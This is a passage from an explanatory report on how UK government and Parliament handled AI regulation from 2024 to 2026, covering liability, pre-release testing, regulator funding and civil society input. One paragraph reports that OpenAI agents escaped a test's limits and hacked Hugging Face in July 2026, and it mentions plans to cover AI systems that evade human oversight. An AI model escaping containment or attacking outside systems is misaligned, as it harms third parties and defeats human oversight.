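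## What government and Parliament did next

The Conservative government published its response to the White Paper consultation in February 2024. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, sent the committee a separate response on 17 April, about two weeks after the two-month deadline. Parliament published the official copy on 2 May as *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). Ministers accepted much of the case for binding rules on developers but postponed introducing them.

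### The government's answers in 2024

In its February response, the government said that "highly targeted" legal requirements might be necessary for the developers of the most powerful systems. Donelan (2024) was firmer in the April response, telling the committee that voluntary measures were useful for now but that every country would eventually have to legislate. She also agreed with it that a law aimed only at LLMs would be premature. She said the government did not yet fully understand the risks or know which measures would reduce them, and she feared that a hasty law would hold back growth without making anyone safer.

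On liability, the government came close to the institute's view. Its early finding, from work with regulators and legal experts, was that responsibility did not fall in the right places along the supply chain. Businesses that use AI could be "on the hook" for risks that arose while someone else was training the model, and existing laws and regulatory powers could make it hard to hold the developer to account. Birtwistle and Ostmann had described much the same problem to the committee, though Donelan credited neither of them. She did not adopt the idea of a Law Commission review, but said the government was engaging legal experts and would publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

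Baroness Stowell replied on 2 May (Stowell, 2024). She was pleased to find more common ground than the government had suggested when it first told the media that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. She welcomed the government's work on safety tests for high-risk models, but criticised it on market competition, the influence of large companies on policy, university funding and above all copyright, where she called its record "inadequate and deteriorating". She did not press for stronger powers for regulators, faster work on the central functions or the liability review, which were the parts of the committee's report closest to the institute's concerns.

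In her reply of 16 May, Donelan (2024) mostly defended existing policy. She also wrote that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Six days later the Prime Minister called a general election, which Labour won in July.

The House of Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November. According to Hansard, Baroness Stowell told peers that relying on existing regulators would work only if they were "properly resourced and empowered", and asked for an update on the central functions. She still wanted mandatory safety tests, but asked the government to confirm that they would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. She also warned against following EU rules for their own sake, and said that many American technology firms and investors preferred the UK's reliance on sector regulators. Lord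 Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, wanted a new White Paper covering the whole field.

Lord Vallance of Balham, a minister in Donelan's former department, answered for the new government, as Hansard records. The government had already said in July's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass, that it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

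### Oversight of developers

Two years later the government had not introduced that legislation. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. Its central finding was that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI authority, but neither version became law.

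Ministers have given several reasons for waiting, with economic growth prominent at first. When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, the minister began his reply with new "AI growth zones" and computing power for British researchers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, who has attended Cabinet since Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, gave a different reason at the Labour conference that September. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). In his view, the UK lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier LLM in the country.

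John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the material's owners, but the law does not forbid training models. Buyers found "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" in UK law. Narayan's argument also does not address the institute's concern, which was about the models that British companies and public bodies use, wherever their developers are. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China.

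Narayan (2026) made a stronger case on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He pointed out that developers increasingly release capable models openly, so no country can protect itself alone. The government therefore plans to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. Narayan also argued that laws achieve little if the state cannot enforce them. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws on child labour had failed. The example supports the institute's case at least as well as the government's, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and no UK body has a comparable general right to inspect AI developers.

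By then the government was under more pressure to act. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

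The government announced its first measures on the day of Narayan's speech. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and look at how serious incidents and near misses could be reported. These measures might not apply to developers, because the government's stated aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and it planned to settle the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". Narayan asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

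That autumn, Birtwistle told Breese that the summer's hacks were the result of people developing and deploying software, "regardless of intent". In his view, only the developers and deployers of the agents could be responsible, because nobody else could have changed the outcome. This is consistent with what he told the Lords in 2023, but it is an easier case because OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents. The institute's original argument was about models that one company builds and another uses.

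The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, dealt with that harder case in September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful. It concluded that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, which is more than the institute had asked for in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers.

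Oversight of upstream developers is still undecided. The Conservative government acknowledged the gap in 2024 and its Labour successor promised to legislate, but neither passed a law. Narayan has not ruled out legislation.

### Testing before release

The government tests advanced models but has not made testing mandatory. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, evaluates them with their developers' co-operation. It has more than a hundred technical experts, and in October 2026 it was evaluating the latest generation of models.

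According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused to allow the tests.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the arrangement still depended on goodwill. Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if it and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, four of which correspond to parts of an approval process like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute had taken from medical devices: a legal right of access to models, independent verification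 of developers' claims, evidence of safety before release, and the power to restrict or halt a model's use.

The committee had started its inquiry only in October, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. At the same session, it questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its recommendations, which do not bind the government, go beyond testing and include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

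### Money, powers and duties for regulators

The government partly adopted the institute's proposal on funding. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to prepare regulators for AI and train their staff, whereas Birtwistle had spoken of tens of millions of pounds a year. Shared equally among more than 95 regulators, the £10 million would be about £105,000 each, perhaps enough for one or two specialists for a year. Donelan conceded that the money would not be a "fix all" solution, and said the government was also exploring more flexible pay so that regulators could recruit specialists.

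The government has spent far more on its own expertise. Donelan put its investment in the AI Safety Institute at £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the renamed body in October 2026. The money helps the state understand advanced models, and regulators may benefit from the research. But it does not pay for an equality regulator to hire data scientists, or give anyone responsibility for AI in recruitment.

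In 2024 the government promised to work with departments and regulators to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. This was closer to what techUK had asked for than to what the institute wanted. A bill that Parliament passed in May 2024 gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over digital markets, including AI, but these powers concern competition. It is still undecided whether regulators more broadly should have standard powers to investigate developers.

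The government made some progress on the central functions. By April 2024 it had a team assessing AI risks across departments and keeping a register of them, and it planned a formal structure for co-ordinating regulators, guided by a steering committee. One stated purpose of the central functions was to find gaps in regulation, one of Birtwistle's concerns. Even so, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that although many regulators dealt with some of the harms from AI, "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

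The government has not adopted a statutory duty on regulators, either the White Paper's duty to have regard to its principles or the stronger version the institute wanted. Instead, Donelan wrote to the main regulators asking them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and the government issued guidance on applying the principles. Published plans make it easier to see what regulators are doing, but the institute had wanted regular reports to Parliament.

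### A public voice in policy

The government adopted a weak version of this proposal. In 2024 it planned to consult on how it assesses AI risks, and one of its teams, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, brought civil society together with industry and academics. But when Donelan listed the partners of the team that assesses AI risks, she named departments, agencies, regulators and AI experts, but not civil society. Baroness Stowell said in the November debate that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions about the risk register, though she did not say whether these included consulting civil society.

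None of this amounts to the formal, funded channels the institute proposed, and the government has not set up the "AI ombudsman" the institute suggested. When the Cabinet Office announced the October 2026 measures, it promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators, but did not mention people affected by AI systems.

Parliament listened to campaigners more than the government did. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from civil society groups, among others, over ten sessions. It heard about AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It concluded that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The government's reply was due by mid-November 2026.
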